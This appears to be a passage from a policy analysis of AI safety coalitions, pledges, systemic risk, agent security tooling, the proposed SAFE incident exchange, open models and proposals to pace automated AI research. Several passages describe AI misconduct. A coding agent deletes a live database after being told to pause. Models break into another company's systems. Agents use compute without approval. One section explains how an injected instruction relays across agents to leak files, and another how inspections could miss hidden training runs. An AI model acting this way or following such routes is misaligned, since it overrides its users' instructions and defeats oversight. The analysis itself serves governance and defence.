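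Some governments want an international body as well. On 22 September, the leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They proposed that UN member states explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The countries included Canada, Finland and Norway (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Seven weeks later, those three signed the Paris Call with the companies, which proposed studying a cooperation mechanism instead of an institution. Including the companies may have made the proposal less ambitious, although the two groups of governments also differed.

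An international body faces much the same obstacle as a voluntary pledge, because states can refuse to join a treaty, interpret it loosely or withdraw, just as companies can. On the same day as the September statement, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A body without the United States could still set conditions for selling models in its members' countries, but it could not inspect an American data centre without American consent.

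British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to bring in more countries. In 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he argues that AI's future must be "shaped by elected governments serving the public" and proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would include human control, openness about risks, quick incident reports and independent checks on developers. He wants world leaders to ratify it at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The G20 has a clear advantage over the Paris Call because it includes both the United States and China. But G20 agreements are not normally legally binding, so the compact could be another voluntary pledge, made by governments instead of companies.

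### What defenders of pledges reply

Defenders of pledges point out that they can be agreed quickly. The Dumfries House Principles took less than three months from the first meeting to publication, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. AI changed a great deal in that time. A weak pledge this year may do more good than a strong law in 2030, especially if the most dangerous models arrive before then.

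Speed is a better defence of the accord than of the principles. The accord's signatories agreed on auditors and deadlines within about nine weeks, which few legislatures could have matched. The principles were also drafted quickly, but much of their content was agreement on values, and disagreement about values probably wasn't holding up safety work.

Pledges can also apply across borders. At least seven of the ten companies that signed the Paris Call are based in countries whose governments did not sign it: Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in the United States, Black Forest Labs in Germany, Domyn in Italy, Sakana AI in Japan and Synthesia in Britain. A treaty among the six governments that signed would have covered these companies only when they did business in one of those six countries.

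But organisers do not fully control who joins. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. A company can choose the pledge that suits it, or the host it most wants to please. No Chinese developer signed either one, so an American company that fears Chinese competition gets no reassurance from either pledge.

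The defenders' best argument may be that pledges can become law. The accord's signatories accepted that lawmakers might later turn its measures into laws or regulations. By then, the companies would have tried the controls, and legislators could see which ones worked. There is a precedent in California, which in 2025 legally required large developers to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, as leading developers had promised to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

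California's law also shows that a statute can be too weak to make developers keep their commitments. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the example of the two developers, breaking the promise while the rival kept it was worth $2 billion, so a $1 million fine would not change the decision. The law probably works more through publicity and company lawyers' reluctance to break any statute, and a pledge also brings publicity.

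A pledge does not always lead to a law. It can give politicians a reason to wait, as when the White House asked for industry standards first. The accord does not commit anyone to legislate. The Paris Call is stronger in this respect because its government signatories promised to clarify liability for large-scale harm. If they do, victims could sue a careless developer even if no regulator had noticed the problem, which would give the developer a financial reason to keep its other promises.

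Some defenders of pledges do not see them as substitutes for regulation. Demis Hassabis values the Dumfries House Principles because they look "beyond regulation" to questions about values, as he told Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). He has also proposed a standards body whose tests could become mandatory, so he presumably does not think principles are enough. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that the principles have a more practical use, because people can later quote them back at the companies. This works best for precise promises. A company that promised to have an auditor by 1 January will find it hard to explain why it has none, but almost any company can argue that it has shared the benefits of AI fairly.

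## Do the bodies' own documents recognise systemic risks?

Most of the coalitions name or work on systemic risks in the legal sense. Some also mention risks from interaction but have put little work or money into them.

To tell a passing mention from a real commitment, it helps to ask whether a body names systemic risk, which of the two meanings it uses, whether any of its work addresses the risk, and whether it has assigned money or staff. A body can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, the World Internet Conference has written far more about risks from interaction than the Frontier Model Forum has, but the Forum has paid for two research projects on the subject, while the Conference promises no funding in its report.

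### The Frontier Model Forum's scope

The Frontier Model Forum focuses mainly on significant risks to public safety and security, and its mission statement names CBRN and advanced cyber threats. It had four workstreams in 2025 and now lists a fifth, on nuclear threats. The biology, cyber and nuclear workstreams deal with harm people might cause with a model's help. The security workstream protects the models themselves, and the frontier frameworks workstream helps companies write rules for handling the most dangerous capabilities.

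The Frontier Model Forum's work covers much of the legal meaning of systemic risk. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess four risks, and the Forum has separate workstreams on two of them, CBRN and cyber offence. Company frameworks address a third, loss of control. The Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes growing agreement among developers that these frameworks should cover CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. That list does not include harmful manipulation, the fourth risk in the Code.

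Outside reviewers also treat the companies' frameworks as a response to systemic risk in the legal sense. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares five developers' frameworks, four of them from Forum members, against a measure that requires clear thresholds for each systemic risk.

The Frontier Model Forum rarely uses the word "systemic". In its May 2026 brief on information sharing, it contrasts misuse in biology and cyber with "more systemic concerns around autonomous action and loss of control". This usage is close to the legal sense, since people could lose control of one model without any other company's model being involved.

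### Why its tests exclude most interaction risks

The Forum's report on frameworks gives four features that make a risk suitable for this special treatment:

- **Marginal risk.** The model adds to the danger, and is not just a substitute for existing tools such as search engines.
- **Severity.** The harm could be catastrophic, for example by costing tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable path to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
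- **Speed or irreversibility.** The harm could happen at once, or be impossible to undo.

Suppose ten payment companies use the same model, and a faulty update stops them all and costs the economy $30 billion. The outage is severe, credible and sudden. But it may fail the test of marginal risk, because an older model with the same ten customers could have caused the same outage. The failure was so large because many companies depended on one model, and a test that compares a new model with existing tools does not measure that dependence.

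Gradual loss of human influence might be irreversible, but a developer could doubt that it meets a different test, credibility, because the evidence for it is mostly reasoning and historical comparison. Lack of precedent does not necessarily exclude a risk, though. The Forum includes the risks of autonomous behaviour, even though it calls them entirely novel and says they lack established methods of assessment.

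The Forum also points out that governments around the world generally acknowledge the risks in these frameworks, while views of other AI risks may vary by culture. This is a fair reason to leave out a subject such as offensive speech, but a weak one for leaving out shared outages, because people in every culture would see a payment system failure as harmful.

The Forum's members may still address other risks. Many developers have broader risk policies, and the frameworks add measures for extreme cases. But each company's policy covers its own products, not dependence across the industry.

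The Forum does recognise one risk that comes from interaction among the developers themselves. It calls this "risk creep": accepted risk gradually rises when developers judge each new model against those already on the market. A fixed standard would prevent this, but could hold back careful companies if their rivals took fewer precautions. The Forum leaves open whether a fixed or relative standard is better, and suggests that common industry-wide practices may help. An association of developers is well placed to work on this, because no single company can set a baseline for the others.

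### What the Forum does about interacting agents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to recognising systemic risks in the interaction sense. It warns that a malicious instruction can enter an agent's memory, spread to other agents and reappear in later decisions. It also says that people probably cannot review every output when many agents work in parallel and influence one another.

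Most of the brief's advice concerns a single organisation's agents. One proposal is that no agent should be able to read private data, read untrusted material and communicate with the outside world all at once. An email agent with all three abilities could follow instructions hidden in an attacker's message and send the attacker confidential emails.

This rule could fail if agents exchange messages. Suppose one agent reads emails from strangers, a second has access to the company's files and a third can send messages to outsiders. Each agent obeys the rule, but a stranger's instruction could pass from the first to the second, and the files could then leave through the third. The company would need to apply the rule to the whole group. If the agents belonged to three different companies, there might be nobody who could do that.

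The Frontier Model Forum had published 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates by the end of July 2026. Six of the titles mention biology or CBRN, and none mentions systemic or multi-agent risk. Titles are weak evidence, since the brief on agent security discusses groups of agents without mentioning them in its title. The Forum's most recent framework, for rating cyber jailbreaks, concerns the safeguards of individual models.

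Lack of awareness probably does not explain the gap. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, sits on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The companion report on managing the risks of agents includes "Multi-Agent Stability" as one of its ten principles.

The Forum has also funded some relevant research. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Two concern groups of AI agents. The Institute for Decentralized AI is studying how to oversee networks of agents, and the University of Toronto is studying whether agents can regulate one another through sanctions, such as punishing rule-breakers. If all 11 grants were the same size, these two would have received just over $0.9 million of the $5.2 million total. The others mainly concern biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of agents.

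The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, worth more than three times the Forum's 2025 revenue, supports research on large networks of agents that belong to different people and companies. Its research agenda, published by Schmidt Sciences, includes building realistic test environments and finding out how networks of agents fail or become volatile. The Forum could reasonably leave this research to others and still help by giving them access to its members' models.

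The Frontier Model Forum's public documents do not show everything it does. *AI-Cyber Workstream* explains that experts review all the workstream's materials before publication because some could help attackers, so the Forum may have unpublished work on attacks that spread between companies. The Forum also breaks down its spending only into programmes, administration and development, so outsiders cannot tell how much each workstream receives.

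### What the companies research on their own

The Forum's members might be studying these risks outside the Forum. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares publications from six American universities with those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which include every Forum member except Amazon.

The researchers started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "oversight", then used an OpenAI model to check which papers concerned safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. A model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories, including alignment, testing, and the safety of agents and groups of agents. For most of the analysis, the researchers divided credit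 by authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

The companies' safety research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Research on the safety of agents was "notably absent". A separate keyword search covered high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with these, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The companies had published about nine papers on finance and six on behavioural problems such as persuasion and excessive agreement with users.

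These figures do not show that companies neglect safety in general. Safety and reliability made up about 16% of their generative AI research, compared with 12% at the universities. The companies' safety papers were also far more influential, judging by citations.

The study is only indirect evidence about systemic risk, because Strauss and colleagues asked whether researchers study AI after its release. A paper on a medical chatbot that gives bad advice would count towards the 4%, although it involves no interaction between systems. A simulation of a thousand trading agents might be very relevant to interaction but count as ordinary testing, since each paper could have only one category. The findings matter here mainly because shared dependence develops after release, once many firms have adopted a model.

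An earlier review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024), found a similar gap. It classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was specifically about multi-agent safety, although DeepMind had published work on how agents interact in general. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Strauss and colleagues reused some of Delaney's data.

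Both reviews also end before agents came into wide use, and before the Forum's grants and its brief on agent security. The companies may have published more on the subject since. They may also keep some findings private, in which case they know more about it than their published research shows.

### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference makes systemic risk a central theme of its November 2026 report. Its claim is that the risks of frontier AI are changing from isolated, local problems into systemic ones that cross organisations and borders. The argument has three steps:

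1. More capable models make some harmful activities cheaper and easier to repeat. Criminals have used synthetic voices to pose as technical support staff, for example.
2. Organisations connect models to real work, so a mistake can become an action. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes.
3. Tools, departments and companies pass the results on to one another, so a mistake can spread and grow. A wrong output might enter an approval process and then affect customer service.

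This is systemic risk in the interaction sense. The report defines frontier AI to include groups of agents as well as individual models. It also cites the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which found in 2025 that a few suppliers provide most of the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. A disruption at one supplier could therefore affect many financial institutions at once.

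The evidence that risks are becoming more systemic is weaker than the explanation of how they could. Media reports of AI incidents and hazards rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. But this count doesn't distinguish unrelated frauds from linked failures, and the Conference acknowledges that changes in media coverage can affect the totals. The deleted database shows that agents can damage real systems, but the damage described was at one company.

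The report divides the risks into five areas:

- **Misuse and criminal risks**, such as fraud, cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge.
- **Information integrity risks**, such as deepfakes and false news that damage public debate.
- **Critical system risks**, where AI errors or too much reliance on AI disrupt hospitals, banks, power supplies or other essential services.
- **Social cognition and structural risks**, which build up slowly through changes in jobs, education, opportunity and people's independent judgement.
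- **Catastrophic and existential risks**, such as loss of control over highly autonomous systems.

Critical system risks and structural risks are closest to the interaction sense of systemic risk, while catastrophic risks and more serious misuse are closest to the legal sense. Information integrity overlaps with harmful manipulation in the EU's Code. The Conference considers misuse, information integrity and critical systems the most pressing now.

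It includes structural risks even though they develop slowly. It recommends long-term monitoring for harms that build up gradually, and testing before release for harms that could be sudden and severe. This is a useful alternative to the Forum's approach, in which speed helps determine whether a risk gets special treatment.

One of its examples shows why monitoring is difficult. A Bank of Korea study found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those losses in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. AI may have replaced junior workers, but employers also changed their hiring for other reasons, and the study could not separate the effects.

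### How prepared countries are

The Conference also assessed how prepared 24 countries are to manage frontier AI. It used 22 indicators across six dimensions and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. The two highest grades count as "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows the share of grades in each dimension that reached this level.

| Dimension | Share with relatively stable arrangements |
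|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

The report's summary highlights three indicators on which fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements:

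- Controls on deployment, such as limits on what a system may do and ways to reduce its risks: five of the 24 countries.
- Governance of data, supply chains and open-source AI: five countries.
- Reporting of incidents and sharing of near misses: six countries.

These are only examples, and at least five other indicators also fell below 30%, including joint exercises and warnings across borders.

Limits on what an agent may do can stop an error from reaching other systems. Supply-chain rules could reveal that many organisations depend on one provider, and shared incident reports could show that the same fault has appeared in several places. But none of the 22 indicators measures how many banks or hospitals use the same model, so a country could score well on supply-chain rules even if all its banks depended on one supplier.

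The grades can also overstate how prepared a country is. A country can reach the second-highest grade for laws and policies if a bill on AI is before its parliament and a regulator has held one meeting about a specific AI product. Neither would prevent much harm by itself. Other countries may be better prepared than their grades suggest, because the researchers relied on public information and counted an arrangement as absent if they found no evidence of it. The sample includes only three lower-middle-income or low-income countries, so it provides little evidence about poorer countries in general.

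The report leaves out military uses, although the Conference recognises that they carry serious risks. This is a large omission in its coverage of systemic risks that arise from interactions between systems. If two armed forces used AI to detect attacks and recommend responses, each system could wrongly classify the other side's precautions as preparations to strike, even if both systems worked as designed.

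The Conference suggests practical work on interaction, including joint evaluations of shared infrastructure, records of how agents communicate and hand over tasks, and tests of whole groups of agents. It also cites the Forum's briefs on agents and information sharing. But the report commits none of its contributors to acting on these suggestions.

### The Paris Call's "cascading systemic risks"

BetaKit reports that, in the Paris Call, the companies agreed to independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns "to prevent cascading systemic risks". A cascade is a chain of failures in which each sets off the next, so the wording suggests the interaction sense of systemic risk.

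Most of the duties concern one developer and its models. A company can disclose a model's limitations and let experts test it without finding out which hospitals, banks or other AI systems depend on it. The shared warnings are more relevant to systemic risks, because a company that learns of a fault in time can disconnect the model or switch to another.

Shutting down a model can stop a cascade, but it can also start one. If an agent is breaking into other companies' computers, its developer should be able to stop it. But if ten payment companies rely on the same model, switching it off would also stop their payments. To use the mechanism safely, the developer would need to know who depends on the model, and those customers would need a backup. The reported duties include neither requirement, so the signatories would have to add both for the Paris Call to deal with cascades properly.

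### The Alignment Project's research topics

The Alignment Project's research addresses loss of control, which is one of the systemic risks, in the legal sense, in the EU's Code. Its topics include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), monitoring models that may not be trustworthy, and game theory.

Success on this agenda would not remove the risks that arise when AI agents interact. Agents that set prices for rival petrol stations could do exactly what their owners wanted and still keep prices high. Better alignment could even make this worse if it made each agent better at raising its owner's profits.

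Some of the research could still help. Game theory, the study of how decision-makers respond to one another, applies naturally to groups of agents, although alignment researchers also use it to design ways for one model to check another. Research on such checks also has to deal with mistakes that the models share. It is unclear how much of the project's £27 million goes to questions like these.

### The answers compared

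The other coalitions say less about interaction, although the Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed an incident exchange, SAFE, that could help reveal faults spreading between organisations. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI has not yet published any standards.

| Body | Does it name systemic risk? | In which sense? | What work addresses it? | What money or staff does it have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
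| Frontier Model Forum | Briefly, when discussing loss of control | Mostly legal | Five workstreams on legal-sense risks; part of a brief on interacting agents | Two of 11 recent grants concern groups of agents; spending and staff by workstream are not public |
| World Internet Conference programme | Yes, as a central theme | Both, with more emphasis on interaction | An annual report series with recommendations | Writing group of 11; the report gives no budget |
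| Paris Call | Yes, as "cascading systemic risks" | The phrase suggests interaction; the duties are mostly legal | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and early warnings | No budget or staff known |
| Alignment Project | Its stated subject is alignment | Legal, through loss of control | 60 research projects | £27 million; the share for interaction is unclear |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Its stated subject is the security of software and agents | Partly legal, through cyber threats | Shared security tools; SAFE could address interaction | Members contribute tools; no published budget in the founding statement |
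| White House Accord | It names cyber, biological and chemical threats | Legal | Each company's own controls | Each company hires its own auditor; amounts are not known |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not yet known | Not yet known | Planned standards for testing and incident reports | Not yet known |

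## Does the technical work support the policies these bodies want?

A coalition can build good tools that don't support the policy it asks for. One way to check is to work out what governments would need to know or have before acting on each demand, and see whether the coalition is producing it. The Open Secure AI Alliance, the employees behind the statement Pacing the Frontier, and the Frontier Model Forum fail this test to different degrees.

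### What the Alliance builds

An AI agent combines a model with a harness (the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions), permissions, safeguards and logs. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes open-source tools that Alliance members have contributed for each of these parts.

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its payroll software. Several of the tools could work together:

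1. Okta's software establishes which agent is asking for access and connects it to the payroll program.
2. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs the agent in a sandbox that limits what it can see and do. The company might let it edit code but not read salaries.
3. Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing access rules, lets the company forbid particular actions, such as changing a bank account number.
4. Uber's ADR system records the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results, so that investigators can trace a mistake. It already covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.
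5. If the model stops working halfway through, LangChain's software can resume the job from a saved point with a different model.

The fallback in the last step makes the company less dependent on one provider, which reduces a systemic risk in the interaction sense.

The Alliance also plans common standards for sandboxes and for records of what agents do, according to Bluewin, although members take on no legally binding obligations. A common record format would let investigators combine logs when an agent passes through several companies' systems.

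### How SAFE would work

Members would have to do more under the Alliance's proposed incident exchange, SAFE. Under the draft published in August 2026, they would report any case in which an AI system got into another organisation's systems without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no authorisation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that members would have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, logs and credentials.

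If a company discovered on Monday 7 December that its agent had copied a customer's files, it would have 72 hours, until Thursday, to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would have to send SAFE a confidential report by Friday, four business days after the discovery. It would publish its preliminary findings by 6 January, where appropriate, and explain by 7 March how it had fixed the problem. It would have to report the incident even if the agent had treated its environment as a simulation.

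SAFE would then look for failures that recur across reports, recommend controls and perhaps publish tests that other companies could run. A government would need this kind of knowledge to write good rules for sandboxes.

Companies may be reluctant to report incidents because SAFE offers no safe harbour, so a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but that was in the week the draft came out, before anyone had had to report anything. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents SAFE as a way to learn from incidents without blame or enforcement, which may encourage companies to report but leaves nobody to act if they don't. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

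### The Alliance's case for open models

The Alliance wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that blanket restrictions would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. It also asks for public investment in shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and attack simulators. The members' tools support the request for investment well because they show what the money could buy.

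The argument against restrictions rests on two events in the summer of 2026. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, closed models refused to help the company analyse the attack because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions.

The other event was the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The White House raised a security flaw in them, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the resulting export controls took both models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The Next Web reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders called for the ban to be reversed. A security team that had built its defences on Mythos would have suddenly lost them.

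A second closed provider would have let that team keep working during the shutdown. It might not have helped Hugging Face, because closed models from different companies tend to refuse similar requests. An open model on the defender's own computers deals with both problems, since nobody else can switch it off or decide what it will refuse.

Closed developers offer a partial solution. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give trusted security specialists access to advanced cyber capabilities. A company that enrolled before an attack might not face the same refusals. But it would still depend on the developer and the US government, so the case for having a model under one's own control is strong.

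It is less clear how capable that model has to be. Hugging Face managed with GLM 5.2, an open model that already existed. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July 2026 industry letter that led to the Alliance, argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. If attackers keep getting better models, GLM 5.2 will not be enough for long, but attackers can also use each stronger open model that is released.

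### Do security tools show that open models are safe?

Most of the Alliance's tools work with closed models as well as open ones, and SAFE would apply to both. They are therefore evidence that companies can make agents safer, whichever kind of model the agents run on. They provide little evidence about whether it is safe to publish a model's weights.

The tools also protect only the people who choose to use them. Mistral has released a safety classifier, a small model that flags harmful material, but a criminal who downloads a large model can run it without the classifier. Cognition, a maker of coding agents, has shown that further training can reduce the alignment and security risks of models derived from open ones, though someone else could use further training to reintroduce those risks.

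Even good evidence about cyberattacks would not settle the question for other dangers. A defender who uses a model to find a software flaw can often repair it within days. Dario Amodei, in a reply published by Anthropic, worries that biology is different because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. In that case, giving both sides the same model would favour the attacker, and none of the tools described above addresses this problem.

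To support a conclusion about all the risks of open models, the Alliance would need at least three kinds of evidence that its security tools do not supply:

- how much a model helps attackers and defenders in each field, including biology
- whether its safeguards survive when a skilled person tries to remove them
- how much danger its release adds to that of models people can already download

The Alliance opposes *blanket* restrictions. To defend that position, it only has to show that some open models do more good than harm, which the Hugging Face case makes plausible. The industry letter also acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control them after release.

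But few of its opponents want a blanket ban. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated one. He wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, with less capable ones exempt. The Alliance's founding statement favours "rigorous evaluation" but does not say whether governments should require it before release, or what should happen to a model that fails. The Alliance's technical work hardly addresses these harder policy questions.

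The analyst firm Futurum Group, in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, warns buyers not to mistake the number of companies endorsing the claim for proof of it.

### Who profits from each position

NVIDIA gains from open models because it sells chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that free alternatives could force OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices, when both were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Trump adviser David Sacks, like Cohere's Aidan Gomez, suspects that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

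The companies' positions match these interests only roughly. Google and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, and Amodei argues that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

Anthropic has also made an argument like the Alliance's. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that the order would not eliminate the capability because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had it too. The Next Web notes that the open-weights letter made much the same case in July. The cases differ in one way that favours Anthropic, since OpenAI could also have restricted GPT-5.5, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

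Each side's financial interest is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but it doesn't show that the side's argument is wrong. NVIDIA, for example, would profit from open models whether or not they made defenders safer.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research done largely by AI systems. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later had more than 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories worry that AI could soon design its successors faster than people can understand or control them.

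They want the option of a coordinated slowdown, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the companies want a neutral arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Such an arrangement would require several tools.

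One is a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing most of the code merged into its codebase, but the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of speed. If writing code takes half the time a research project needs, a model that writes all of it instantly only doubles the pace, because the rest of the work, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. A useful measure would have to cover the whole research process.

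The participants would also need to agree on when to slow down. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have used tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts strongly supported the principle, but they might disagree about which capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous" when a real model is waiting for release.

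An agreement then has to limit something, and computing power is an obvious candidate because it takes large buildings full of chips. But the limit would have to change as methods improved. If an agreement halved the computing power each company may use for research, and AI agents then found methods that made each chip twice as productive, research would continue at its old pace without anyone breaking the agreement.

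Verification may be the hardest part. If a company with 20 data centres hid a forbidden training run in one of them, an inspector who visited five at random each month would have a 25% chance of finding it in any given month. The chance of finding a six-month run would be about 82% (1 − 0.75^6), but the inspector would probably miss a run that lasted only one month. Permanent monitors on the chips could catch short runs, provided that companies trusted them not to leak trade secrets.

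A developer may even need to check its own compliance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development (2025)* recommends tools for detecting AI agents that seriously misuse computing power inside the company that built them. Without such tools, a company could sincerely promise to stay under a limit and then exceed it because its agents started work no employee had approved.

### Who is working on these tools?

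The coalitions have produced parts of what pacing would require, mostly for other purposes.

| What pacing needs | Related work by coalitions | What that work does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of automated progress | Forum publications on capability tests and on measuring training compute | A shared measure of how much AI speeds up research |
| An agreed trigger | Forum guidance on the thresholds that each company sets | One threshold that applies to every developer |
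| Verification | Alliance tools that record agents' actions; outside evaluations promised in the Paris Call | Inspectors with access to data centres |
| Control of AI agents that do research | Alignment Project research on monitoring; Alliance sandboxes | Assurance that the methods work on the most capable agents |
| Legal permission | Forum request for antitrust guidance on sharing security information | Permission for competitors to slow down together |
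| International agreement | Paris Call plan to study a mechanism for cooperation | Commitments from the United States and China |

The clearest gap is in funding for verification. The Frontier Model Forum's listed themes for its latest grants include neither the pace of research nor ways to verify a slowdown. The Alignment Project spends far more, but mainly on alignment. Researchers would want the extra time from a slowdown for alignment research, but an inspector could not use that research to determine whether a company had slowed down.

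The signatories can fairly reply that their statement says the tools do not exist, and that they are asking the government to help because no company can build an international system alone. Since they are asking for help developing the tools, the lack of tools does not undermine their request. Still, their employers could begin without the government. The Forum says it will spend the rest of the AI Safety Fund on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. After two rounds of grants, at most about $2.8 million of the original $12 million is left. That could pay for a first study of how to measure automated research, but not for a global system of inspection.

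In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading developers to work together on pacing. They said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The statement's vagueness also makes it harder to know which tools to build first. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complains that "emerging risks" could mean models that escape from test environments today or future machines that could wipe out humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many people to sign. The ambiguity still matters, because better sandboxes and a delay of a few weeks might deal with today's escapes, whereas the risk that worries Soares would require limits on training,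 and therefore inspectors.

### The Forum's comments and its rule against lobbying

The Frontier Model Forum can respond to government consultations and testify to Congress without breaking its rule against lobbying, because US lobbying law generally exempts both. By the end of July 2026, it had published five consultation responses and one testimony.

The Forum's members also argue for policies on their own. Anthropic, for example, has backed state AI laws and a federal regulator. Four of the six members signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic refused, so any clear position the Forum took on open models would have contradicted at least one member. Its rule therefore helps hold the group together.

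The Frontier Model Forum's comments mostly fit its technical work. In March 2025, its *FMF Response* (2025) asked the government to invest in the science of measuring AI capabilities and in ways of managing their risks. Five weeks later, the Forum published the first of a series of technical reports on these subjects. Its December 2024 comment on chemical and biological models, *FMF US AISI Chem Bio RFI Response* (2024), drew on its biology workstream and dealt mainly with how specialised models interact with the general-purpose models it studies. The Forum published a classification of biological safety tests 17 days later.

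Some requests in the 2025 comment depended on knowledge that the Forum could never produce. For example, the Forum wanted federal laboratories to test models for national security risks, arguing that the government has intelligence about weapons that does not exist anywhere else. That is a good reason for government testing, and no technical report by the Forum would make it much stronger.

The Forum's technical work closely fits the policies it requests, partly because it requests so little. Its comments do not propose rules on market concentration, employment or dependence on a few providers, and its reports do not study them. In March 2026 it recommended research and guidance on how groups of agents interact, but the entry on this subject in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) is one sentence that mentions new risks and opportunities for defenders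 without naming any. Three months later, the Forum published a brief on agent security that explains how an attack can spread between agents, so in this case the technical work was broader than the policy request.

*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) comes closer to advocacy. Meserole told a House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI risks instead of creating entirely new ones. The Forum runs one of the existing channels. Two months later the Alliance proposed a new one, SAFE. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both bodies, even though the two differ on whether to create new channels.

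Meserole's advice may still be right, because companies share more readily with people they already trust. But SAFE would collect detailed evidence from businesses that use AI as well as from developers, and the Forum's private channel for six companies does not.

### Can a coalition rely on other people's evidence?

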